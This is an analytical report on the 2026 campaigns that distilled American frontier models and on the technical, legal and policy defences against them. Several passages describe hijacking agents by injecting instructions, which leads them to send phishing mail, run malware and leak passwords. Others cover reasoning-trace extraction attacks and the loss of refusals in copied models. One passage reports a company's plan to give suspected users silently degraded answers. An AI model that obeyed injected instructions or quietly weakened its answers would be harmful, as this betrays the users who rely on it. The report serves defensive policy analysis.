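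There is little evidence that unprotected copies add to this danger. None of the government tests of Chinese models described here measured whether the models answered hazardous biology questions correctly. Even after training for the purpose, gpt-oss did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, which is the kind of help a novice would need. A person who wants such help may also get some from a protected model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* mentions a study of terrorist groups that jailbreak commercial chatbots to plan attacks. But a company can notice this and close the account, whereas nobody sees what a person asks a model running at home. Given how many people a successful biological attack could kill, even a small increase in its probability would matter a great deal.

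Ordinary users take the model as it comes, without stripping out refusals or looking for jailbreaks, so if training on a teacher's answers has made it careless, they feel the full effect. Jahan and Sun's medical copy shows what could go wrong for a patient who trusts such a model. The laboratory findings about lost refusals apply directly to these users, and spending a few hundred dollars to repair the copy would help somewhat, because no attacker is trying to undo the repair.

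Attackers can also take over a user's AI agent by hiding instructions in an email or a document. NIST found in 2025 that agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow such instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' passwords. A year later, none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried could hijack GLM-5.2, but it was hijacked sooner than the American models when CAISI searched for new attacks.

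## Access controls and technical defences against copying

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so the owner of a teacher model has to act while the copier is still collecting answers. The owner can try to block copiers' access to the model or make the answers they collect less useful. American companies have done both, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI reported large improvements. However, their figures mostly concern hidden reasoning, and a copier can still learn a good deal from the output any customer sees.

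### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought from Claude | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewording | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
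| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision; later, reasoning traces | Request metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Long coding tasks, using and coordinating software tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The average across all accounts was about 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a cap on each account's use would have done little to stop the copying.

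OpenAI's case involved far fewer requests, all aimed at hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company first saw low-level activity on 1 July, then counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. As 日本時事新聞 points out, the 16,000 prompts were attempts, so their number doesn't show how much reasoning the operators obtained.

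Google's threat intelligence group had described similar attempts on its Gemini models in *Distillation, Experimentation, and (Continued) Integration of AI for Adversarial Use*, published in February. One campaign sent more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attempt in real time. It did not name a company.

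### Who was responsible

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign "with high confidence", based on IP addresses, request metadata, the infrastructure the accounts used and, in some cases, what other companies had seen of the same actors. Metadata that led to particular researchers would be strong evidence, but Anthropic has only described its evidence, so outsiders can't check it.

OpenAI has disclosed even less. It attributes a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and says it is unclear whether the rest is related. Johnson found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post, and the company told him it would share nothing more "for security reasons".

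Some support comes from outside the companies making the accusations. The Stack's *Stolen valor* describes a paper by eight researchers from seven institutions, which suggested that Moonshot may have found a way to obtain hidden reasoning from leading American models. The paper also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A suggestion like this is weaker than Anthropic's claim to have traced accounts to individuals.

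Javaheri and colleagues note that DeepSeek rebutted earlier accusations in 2025, before Anthropic made its accusations about Claude. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment but did not report a reply. Someone probably did harvest answers on a large scale, since three American companies describe much the same activity. Attributing a particular campaign to a developer still relies mostly on the accuser's word.

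### Regional limits and identity checks

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The copiers behind the February campaigns got around this by buying access through resellers. One reseller network held more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. The ban on Chinese customers presumably made access more expensive and less convenient, but it did not keep determined companies out.

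Both companies have since tightened their checks. Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often. OpenAI improved its sign-up controls after July, and since 20 November it has required anyone who resells direct access to its models to pass a review first. Companies that only build a model into their own app don't need approval. Reviewing resellers makes sense because a single reseller can supply thousands of accounts. But a reseller that already breaks the rules won't apply for approval, so OpenAI still has to find it.

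These checks are hardest on honest customers who can't easily prove who they are, such as students, new companies and independent security researchers. The regional limit excludes honest Chinese users, including academics who might want to study Claude's safety.

Vetting users of the strongest models is a narrower control. A copier without approval for Mythos 5 or OpenAI's most advanced cyber functions gets only filtered answers or refusals on the restricted subjects. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable 5, which is some evidence that this control works. Javaheri and colleagues are sceptical of most defences but consider this one sensible because it restricts a single field.

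The same approach would be ruinous for ordinary programming, which most customers pay for and most copiers want. Even in hacking, it limits legitimate security researchers without approval to the weaker model's help, while a copier can turn to a less protected model, as Zhipu did.

### Detecting coordinated use

Anthropic's detection systems look for large numbers of repetitive requests focused on one narrow skill, and for signs that separate accounts are working together. A single request for a careful analysis of some data looks innocent, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. OpenAI also looks for links between requests and accounts, then bans all the linked accounts.

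OpenAI says it now takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, after a large increase over the summer. According to 许, Anthropic reported in October tens of thousands of bans related to distillation, some less than two hours after an account's first attempt. Counts of bans are a poor measure of success because they rise both when detection improves and when copiers open more accounts. The speed of some bans is more encouraging, because a copier whose accounts last two hours collects little from each and has to keep buying new ones.

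Innocent customers can look like copiers. CNAS notes that OpenAI offers tools for corporate customers to train custom models on its models' outputs. Customers who do this send large numbers of similar requests, as copiers do, and differ from them mainly in having permission. Researchers running long benchmarks and companies using a model to label a million documents also send many similar requests. A mistaken ban could seriously harm a business whose product depends on the model. Both companies share signs of suspicious activity with other developers, and OpenAI wants partners to agree on common standards for bans. This would make it harder for copiers to move from one service to another, but wrongly accused customers might have the same difficulty.

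### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers summaries of their models' reasoning traces but withhold the full text. Copiers have tried to obtain the full traces, and much of the recent defensive work aims to stop them.

OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse such attempts but still answer ordinary requests for an explanation, using past successful attacks as training examples. Classifiers check what the customer sends and what the model returns, including the data it passes to software tools. GPT-6.2 Astra also ties its saved reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and discards the reasoning if someone changes an earlier message.

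Anthropic has similar protections. API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 can't edit the conversation history when they use Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, and a two-stage classifier blocks extraction attempts on its main commercial models. Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying. In September it also began charging again for requests that its most accurate filters block, so that repeated attempts cost the copier money.

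OpenAI measured the effect by having six AI models attack its own. The attackers could see only what an outside customer sees, and they adjusted their approach based on the target's answers. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| What the attacker tried to obtain | GPT-6 Astra, defences at launch | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind an earlier answer | 54.0% | 0.2% |
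| Reasoning behind the current answer | 22.9% | 0.9% |

This is a large improvement on a reasonably demanding test. Because both the model and the defences changed, the results don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI has started adding some of the new defences to GPT-6 Astra, and repeating the test on that model would help separate the two effects.

A copier who made 16,000 independent attempts could expect about 8,640 successes at a success rate of 54.0%, and 32 at 0.2%. But real attempts aren't independent, because a copier who finds a method that works will keep using it until OpenAI notices. A low average success rate is therefore little reassurance if one reliable method remains. OpenAI seems aware of this, since it advises other developers to record successful attacks and try them again after every update.

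Based on "early evidence" from actual use, Anthropic estimated that copiers were harvesting 90% to 99% less data than before. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is 10 to 100 times lower, so the estimate covers reasoning but not ordinary answers. According to 日本時事新聞, it also covers only Anthropic's own platform, although the February campaigns had reached Claude through other companies' cloud services as well. The estimate also leaves out any extraction that Anthropic fails to detect.

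The difference between a 90% and a 99% cut in useful traces greatly affects what a copier can do. If a campaign as large as MiniMax's had collected one useful trace from each of its 13 million exchanges, a 90% cut would leave 1.3 million, more than the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to make its R1 copies. A 99% cut would leave 130,000. For the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba, even a 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million. One useful trace per exchange is a generous assumption, since many exchanges are small steps in a longer task, but a very large campaign can lose most of its traces and still have enough to make a copy.

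These protections cause some problems for honest customers. Software that uses a model for long tasks often shortens the conversation by replacing old messages with a summary or trimming the results of earlier steps. With the newest OpenAI models, such changes can cause the API to discard the reasoning that followed. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and sometimes gives a worse answer. OpenAI recommends that developers add to the history without rewriting it, and provides its own way of compressing conversations that keeps the later reasoning. Anthropic also acknowledges that some developers had to change their software.

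Anthropic says its classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. Extraction attempts may also be rare, so most of the requests it blocks could still be innocent. Hypothetically, if honest customers send 10 million requests and copiers make 5,000 attempts, a classifier that catches every attempt and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest requests would block 15,000 requests. Two-thirds of them would be honest. Anthropic charges for blocked requests, so some honest customers pay for answers they don't get. OpenAI's November report gave no rate of wrongful blocks, so readers can't tell how its fall to 0.2% affected legitimate users.

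### What further training does to these defences

Protecting the full traces doesn't help if a copier can do nearly as well without them. Javaheri and colleagues suspect that it can, because most tests of defences stop at distillation, while a capable copier would continue with reinforcement learning.

To test which methods a copier would have reason to use, researchers trained a set of open-weight models on mathematics in different ways. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone. A defence that only makes the copy unreliable after distillation may therefore delay a copier but not stop them.

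The researchers then tested how much protection summaries provide, starting with an open-weight teacher whose full reasoning they could see. Immediately after distillation, a copy trained without the full traces did worse than one trained with them, but after reinforcement learning there was essentially no gap on the harder mathematics tests. Results were similar with two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, when the copier used only what those companies return to any customer. The researchers also copied Gemini Flash 3.6 this way, but had no full traces for comparison because Google had already fixed the weakness that exposed them. They told all three companies about the results before publishing.

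If this holds for larger models, the percentages overstate how much the autumn's improvements matter. Anthropic and OpenAI have made the full traces much harder to get, but they still sell the summaries and answers. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough for someone to work out roughly how the model reasoned. A company could withhold more, but then a mathematician who asks for a proof might not get the steps they need.

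Their evidence comes only from mathematics tests, and none of the copies that went through reinforcement learning had more than 3 billion parameters. OpenAI's comparison used a much stronger teacher and tested hacking. Copies trained on full traces still did better after light reinforcement learning, and this result is probably the better guide for a copier who wants hacking skills. If longer training narrows that gap, hiding traces will hold back copiers with little computing power more than large companies, which are the most likely to build a dangerous model.

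Javaheri and colleagues propose batch-level defences, which would examine many related requests together and intervene while the copier was still collecting data. Most current defences check one request and its response at a time, and a request for a proof looks the same whoever sends it. Batch-level defences could also catch copiers who use the teacher only to grade their own model's answers, as DeepSeek allegedly did. Hiding the teacher's reasoning does not prevent this kind of copying.

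When the researchers wrote in September, they thought companies were recognising such patterns only in hindsight. Group bans and two-hour responses suggest that companies have since come closer to recognising them in real time. The hard part is still recognising that requests from scattered accounts belong together. The researchers haven't built or tested a batch-level defence, so they have less evidence for their proposal than for their criticism.

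### Answers altered to be poor training data

Another approach changes the text itself, so that it still helps the reader but teaches a copy badly. The best-known version is antidistillation sampling. A model normally chooses each token v with some probability p(v). The defence estimates how much harm training on that token would do to a typical copy's performance, calls the estimate Δ(v), and adjusts the probabilities so that

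p′(v) ∝ p(v) × e^(λΔ(v))

where λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 nothing changes. In an invented example, a model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. If only the second would harm a copy, with Δ = 1, then at λ = 1 the probabilities become about 0.36 and 0.64. The model now usually picks the token it had thought less suitable, which shows why the method tends to damage the answers as well.

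Javaheri and colleagues tested the method at three strengths with two small Qwen models. The table shows how much performance the teacher lost and what happened to the copy.

| Strength | Teacher's relative loss | Copy after distillation | Copy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Worse than an ordinary copy | Almost level with an ordinary copy |
| Mild | 30% | Worse than an ordinary copy | Almost level with an ordinary copy |
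| High | 86% | Much worse | Still worse |

At the two lower strengths, the copies ended up better than a model that had reinforcement learning but no teacher, so the altered answers were still useful to the copier. Only the highest strength had a lasting effect, and it left the teacher hardly worth copying or using. The researchers think a company would not accept even a 10% loss, and in a competitive market they are probably right. These were very small models, and someone may yet find an alteration that harms the copy more than it harms the customer. But any new method should have to pass the same test, with the copy measured after reinforcement learning.

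A company can also give worse answers only to the people it suspects. Anthropic did something like this when it released Fable 5 in June. The company said, in a passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), that it would limit the model's help with developing competing models by changing the prompt or the model's internal workings. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These limits would be invisible to users, unlike the company's interventions against distillation, hacking or dangerous biology.

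Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. Because they are silent, a copier can't easily learn which requests set off the safeguard. They are also unfair to anyone the company misjudges. A customer who sees a refusal can complain or use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a weaker answer may blame their own code or publish a misleading evaluation of the model. This could affect academic AI research more than the small share of traffic suggests, because researchers do the kind of work the safeguard is meant to detect.

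### Watermarks

A watermark may help to prove that a model was copied, though it doesn't prevent copying. Each time the model generates a token, it uses a secret key to divide the possible tokens into two groups and slightly favours one group, which readers don't notice. A copy trained on enough of this text may acquire the same preference, and whoever holds the key can then test for it.

With plenty of text, a tester can detect even a faint preference for the favoured group. If the group contains half the tokens, an unrelated model should choose from it about 50,000 times in 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 158. A copy that chooses from it 51% of the time would do so about 51,000 times, which is more than six standard deviations above the expected number and very unlikely to be chance. The calculation assumes that tokens are independent, which is only approximately true of real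 text.

Watermarks are vulnerable to rephrasing because the pattern lies in the wording. Javaheri and colleagues cite research showing that rephrasing the text often removes them. A copier who has another model rewrite the answers before training would keep most of the substance and could lose the watermark. Copiers often clean and reformat their data, so they might remove a watermark without ever suspecting it was there.

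A positive result would not by itself prove deliberate copying. People post a great deal of AI-written text online, and a developer might train on some of it without opening an account with the company that produced it. A strong preference in one narrow skill would be better evidence of deliberate copying than a weak one everywhere. Even so, a reliable watermark would be valuable in the present dispute because an accuser could let an independent expert test the suspect model with the key, and the public would no longer have to rely on a description of metadata.

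### Users who need to see the reasoning

Some customers have good reasons to want the full traces. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them to follow what an AI agent is doing. He accepts that a trace isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. An operator who sees less of the trace may notice the problem too late to stop the agent from, for example, deleting important files.

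OpenAI was already showing only summaries before November, so the recent changes mostly closed unofficial ways to get the full traces. A summary may reveal that an agent has misunderstood its task, but it is less likely to include a brief remark that the agent intends to skip a safety check. OpenAI and Anthropic can still monitor the full traces themselves, but they don't know what each customer wanted the agent to do. A company might reasonably give full traces to vetted customers who run agents in sensitive places, as it already does with its models' strongest hacking abilities. Each of these customers would be another possible source of leaks, so the company would need to limit how many traces they could keep.

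Hiding a model's reasoning also hinders outside researchers. According to Interconnects, some very prominent early research on reasoning models built on Gemini. Researchers who want to know whether a model's reasoning is honest need the reasoning itself, because a summary written by another model could leave out the passages they are looking for. They can study open-weight models, whose full traces are visible, but the results may not apply to the strongest closed models. Customers who insist on visible reasoning may also switch to open-weight models, many of which have weaker safeguards.

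Hiding reasoning traces has one benefit for customers. Javaheri and colleagues mention reports that showing summaries instead keeps models from revealing passwords and other secrets that appear in their reasoning. They regard summaries as a useful precaution that makes copying somewhat more work, even if it doesn't prevent it.

The evidence so far provides a reasonable but modest case for hiding traces. The companies' own tests show that full traces make a better copy, and someone who wants to misuse a model has no right to them. But the benefit may shrink with further training, while the loss to operators and researchers continues. Giving vetted researchers access would remove much of that loss at little risk, because a study of honesty needs only thousands of traces, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands a copier wants.

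### The incentive to do nothing

Copiers are paying customers, and Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of their traffic. It also says the industry's incentives often favour leaving copiers alone. Defences cost money to build and annoy some honest customers. A company that spends less on defences can offer a slightly more convenient product and take the business that others refuse.

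Any one company's defences have a limited effect, because a copier who finds Claude too well guarded can try another good model. Anthropic has therefore asked other developers, cloud platforms and companies that host models to adopt similar defences. OpenAI has shared with the Frontier Model Forum what it learned from the July campaign, and says other companies' models had the same weakness.

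## Terms of service, law and government action

A company that catches someone copying its model can close the copier's accounts the same day, but it needs a court or a government to win damages or keep the copy off the market. American developers' contracts forbid the copying, but they are hard to enforce against a company in China, and no other branch of law fits the conduct well. The American government spent much of 2026 documenting the problem, but by mid-October it had not put any company on its trade blacklist for distillation.

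### What the terms forbid

In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using outputs to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". Google's Gemini API terms had almost the same wording, and Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using its services to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models".

Some open-weight developers permit the training on model outputs that these companies forbid. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, one of the least restrictive, and expressly permitted "distillation for training other LLMs". Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 lets developers train other models on Llama's outputs if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

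The American clauses are meant to protect a business from competitors rather than to prevent misuse. A criminal group that trained a private hacking tool on Claude's answers might not break the competition clause, since it would sell nothing that competes with Claude. The group would break Anthropic's separate rules on harmful use.

American developers may not respect one another's clauses either. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary from the legal research institute LawAI, quotes Elon Musk's testimony that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". If Musk is right, a developer that sued over distillation could face awkward questions about its own training data.

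### What a contract can do

Breaking the terms is a breach of contract, so the company can end the service and sue for damages or an injunction. When the legal scholars Henderson and Lemley reviewed the matter in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), developers had suspended accounts, but none had sued for either remedy. Henderson and Lemley thought the companies probably had good reason not to sue, because it is doubtful that courts would enforce the terms.

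A contract binds only those who agreed to it. A copier who buys access through a reseller may never have accepted Anthropic's terms, and the reseller may have accepted them under thousands of false names. The Berkeley researchers who copied ChatGPT in 2023 took most of their conversations from a public website, so they did not need an OpenAI account for that part of the data.

A developer may be unable to enforce its terms of service even against a copier who agreed to them. An American judgment against a company in Beijing has little effect unless the company has assets in the United States or a Chinese court chooses to enforce it.

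The teacher model's owner would also have to prove its loss. The copier paid for the answers, so the loss is mainly the sales to customers who later chose the copy. Suppose the copy takes $100 million of sales from the owner. If the copier's model would have taken $80 million without any copying, the breach caused a loss of only $20 million. Nobody outside the copier's company can estimate the $80 million with any confidence, for the same reason that nobody can say how much Chinese models gained from copying American ones.

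American copyright law may defeat a claim for breach of terms of service, because it overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a contract claim by the lyrics website Genius, which had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court held that it couldn't use a contract to gain similar control over them. A developer that doesn't own its model's outputs would face the same argument. Other courts have been more willing to enforce such terms, so the result could depend on which court heard the case.

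Henderson and Lemley argue that restrictive terms of service for AI models discourage good-faith research, restrict competition and create something close to copyright where none should exist. They expect courts to be less willing to enforce clauses against competition than clauses against harmful use, but they doubt that either is enforceable. They accept that this leaves developers with fewer tools against misuse. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI are harmful than leave it to each company's terms.

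### Copyright, trade secrets and computer misuse

Copyright protects a developer's software code, but someone who copies a model using only its answers never copies the code. Sokhansanj explains that the answers are a poor basis for a copyright claim because American law doesn't recognise an AI system as an author and protects its output only where a person contributed enough to it. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights the company has in the output to the customer. Patents don't help developers much either, since training on a model's answers doesn't by itself use a patented method.

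Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers, so a single answer hardly qualifies. The dispute is about whether millions of answers together reveal something secret. Toner thinks recreating a competitor's training data through distillation could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. IAPS thinks a model's abilities, extracted in bulk, may qualify as a trade secret, but concedes that this would be a novel interpretation.

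The nearest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which an appeals court let a trade secret claim proceed against people accused of collecting so many life insurance quotes from a public website that they acquired much of the database behind it. Sokhansanj doubts that the case applies to distillation, because it involved a proprietary database and an allegation of copied software code.

A trade secret claim may be stronger for hidden reasoning. In July Sokhansanj saw no evidence that copiers were getting full reasoning traces, but OpenAI's September account of operators who extracted protected reasoning now provides some. OpenAI hides this text from all customers and works to keep it hidden, which is much closer to what trade secret law requires. It would still have to show what the operators obtained. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, some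 copiers have a model reconstruct its reasoning after it has answered. The model might make up plausible reasoning, which wouldn't be the company's secret. A win in court also wouldn't stop copiers from training on the summaries and answers that the companies sell, which in one set of experiments worked about as well after reinforcement learning.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*, which involved a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money. The search was not a crime under the Act because the officer was allowed to use the database, despite his improper purpose. By the same reasoning, a customer who collects Claude's answers to train a rival model probably does not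 violate the Act, though doing so breaches the terms of service.

Sokhansanj considers ban evasion the most promising basis for a legal claim, because a copier who returns under a false identity after the company has cut off access is evading a barrier, not just ignoring a rule. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act convictions of people who used other people's credentials on a public state website to reach protected records. Among the public accusations, Anthropic's description of a reseller network that replaced each banned account fits this theory best.

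It would still be hard to bring the people responsible to trial if they live in China. American prosecutors have a better chance against resellers with staff or bank accounts in the United States or an allied country. All these legal theories concern how the copier got the answers, so a court could punish the copier years later without making the resulting model any safer.

### American measures in 2026

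The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy sent a memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of federal departments and agencies on 23 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. In it, Michael Kratsios, the office's director, attributed "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns to foreign entities based mainly in China. The memorandum imposes no penalties, but Kratsios promised to warn American companies of distillation attempts, help them coordinate, work out best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" against the copiers, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

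Kratsios also said that distillation lets copiers "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Experiments on copied models support a weaker claim. Refusals often fade in training without anyone intending it, and copying a model from its outputs does not transfer the teacher's filters.

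The main bill in Congress is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, which Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. It protects only "closed-source, American-owned" models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0 a week later, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*.

The government would have 180 days after the bill became law to determine which foreign "entities of concern" had extracted abilities from American models and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. It would publish a list of the attackers, report to Congress 30 days later and update the report every year for three years. A committee of agencies would then vote on whether to add the companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American suppliers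 need a licence to sell to. The president could also freeze the companies' assets, but would not have to. Just Security defends this discretion because a threat is useful in bargaining only if the president can also withhold the punishment.

The bill was still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. Just Security had written in the spring that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill.

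The administration could have added the companies to the Entity List without a new law. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, a top White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable to build Kimi K3 (*White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, CyberScoop, 2026). Fable 5 had been public only since June, so its answers could have influenced only the last stages of Kimi K3's training. In October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that no listing over distillation had followed.

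On 8 September the NSA, FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies describe a grey market of resellers, known as transfer stations, that get round regional limits and hide where requests come from. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them. They added that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation.

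The advisory is guidance, so no company has to follow it. It recommends that developers subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that customers who were wrongly suspected could not tell that their answers had been altered. Anthropic's silent limits on Fable 5 have the same problem. Informing researchers helps only if the company already knows who they are.

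A bipartisan bill followed in October. The bill would have NIST, the federal standards agency, help companies counter foreign distillation, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

The measure with the most immediate effect is a Commerce Department rule. Since 19 November, it has required licences that restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Its stated aim does not mention distillation, but it could hamper those who copy models, because reinforcement learning after distillation takes a great deal of computing power.

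The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Chinese AI companies on the early effects of these measures. Z.ai did not release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November as planned, and one person partly attributed this to American companies' better defences against distillation. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If the account of GLM-5.5 is right, it is some of the best evidence that copying had been making a real difference to a leading Chinese developer. However, the account rests on one anonymous source, and Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same month.

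### China's reply

China rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the April memorandum's claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The State Department had meanwhile sent American diplomats a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and told them to raise the matter with other governments. TechRadar's report on the cable quoted an earlier embassy statement that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on AI development in China, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

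These replies don't address the particulars, such as the claim that request metadata led to named researchers. But the American side has published its conclusions with very little of the evidence behind them, so a company has little to rebut in detail. H.R. 8283 could lead to more disclosure. Just Security notes that governments usually base sanctions on records they don't disclose, and argues that a public list with yearly reports would make part of that record public.

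### Penalties for copiers

Proposals for government action differ in whom they would bind, and so in what they could do about an unprotected copy.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | Possible benefit for safety | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for copying | Developers that copy | Fewer or less capable copies | Copies already published; unsafe models that nobody copied |
| Duties on resellers | Sellers of access to models | Copiers and other abusers find it harder to hide | Resellers in countries that don't cooperate |
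| Sharing of evidence | Nobody; it lets teachers' owners cooperate | Faster bans across several services | Text that copiers find in public |
| Rules on released models | Anyone who releases a capable model | Testing and safeguards, whatever the model's origin | Changes that users make to downloaded weights |

Only the rules on released models directly address missing safeguards. The other three can reduce the number of copies or how capable they are. Under H.R. 8283, a copier could be listed as an attacker even if its model was excellent at refusing harmful requests. A developer that released a dangerous model without copying anyone would not be listed.

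IAPS nevertheless argues for penalties. It says the accused companies presumably knew they were breaking the terms and went ahead because the expected cost was trivial compared with the gain. In its hypothetical example, copying saves a developer $50 million and costs it at most $1 million in banned accounts. If the government acted against one copier in four, the penalty would have to cost about $196 million to cancel out the expected gain. Few fines are that large, but losing access to chips might cost a developer that much.

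IAPS therefore recommends that the government consider using the Entity List, which would lead officials to deny licence applications by default. It also suggests considering the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which requires the president to impose at least five of twelve sanctions on foreigners who knowingly commit or benefit from significant theft of trade secrets. The government first used the law in February 2026. The law also covers those who significantly support such theft, which might include resellers, but it applies to distillation only if distillation counts as trade secret theft.

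The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025 over its alleged help to the Chinese military. By the agencies' account, Z.ai was still extracting billions of tokens from American models in 2026, and it released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June. The listing did not stop Z.ai from copying, perhaps because Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad. The November rule is meant to close that gap, so being listed may restrict a company more from now on.

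Penalties also come too late for models that people can download. According to an analysis of the Chinese AI industry cited by Just Security, other developers gain abilities from the open weights and published techniques of a few leading laboratories. Sanctions on the original copier don't easily reach those developers.

Hansen makes a different safety argument for penalties, that slowing Chinese developers would give American ones more time to make their own models safe. This could help, but only if American companies use the time for safety work, which H.R. 8283 doesn't require.

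### The risk to open models and research

Toner told the senators that a policy aimed only at distillation could easily do more harm than good, because it might restrict how American companies sell their models or take staff away from detecting Chinese use of those models for cyberattacks. She also listed thefts that didn't involve distillation. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, a jury convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of taking confidential files, many of them about AI chips, and intruders took four terabytes of data from the training-data supplier Mercor in the spring. The worst case for safety would be the theft of a leading model's weights, which would give the thief the whole model rather than just part of its ability.

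Critics of H.R. 8283 object that it relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service to define the offence, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026). These terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could in effect widen a federal offence by rewriting its terms. The critics want the law to punish only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction of a model's abilities.

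Either definition would cover a foreign company that runs thousands of accounts under false names to train its model. Only the broader definition would cover a company that buys a single account in its own name and trains a small rival model, because that company breaks the terms but deceives nobody. A company that trains on conversations people have posted online may have agreed to no terms and opened no accounts, so probably neither definition would cover it. The narrower definition seems better because it still covers the conduct that all the accusers describe and gives companies no new power over people who use their models openly.

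The critics also fear that the government would accept the AI companies' claims about who belongs on the list without checking them. They want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation and to explicitly protect open models and safety research. The first request is reasonable because the companies have released so little evidence, and the government could meet it with little difficulty where its case is strong.

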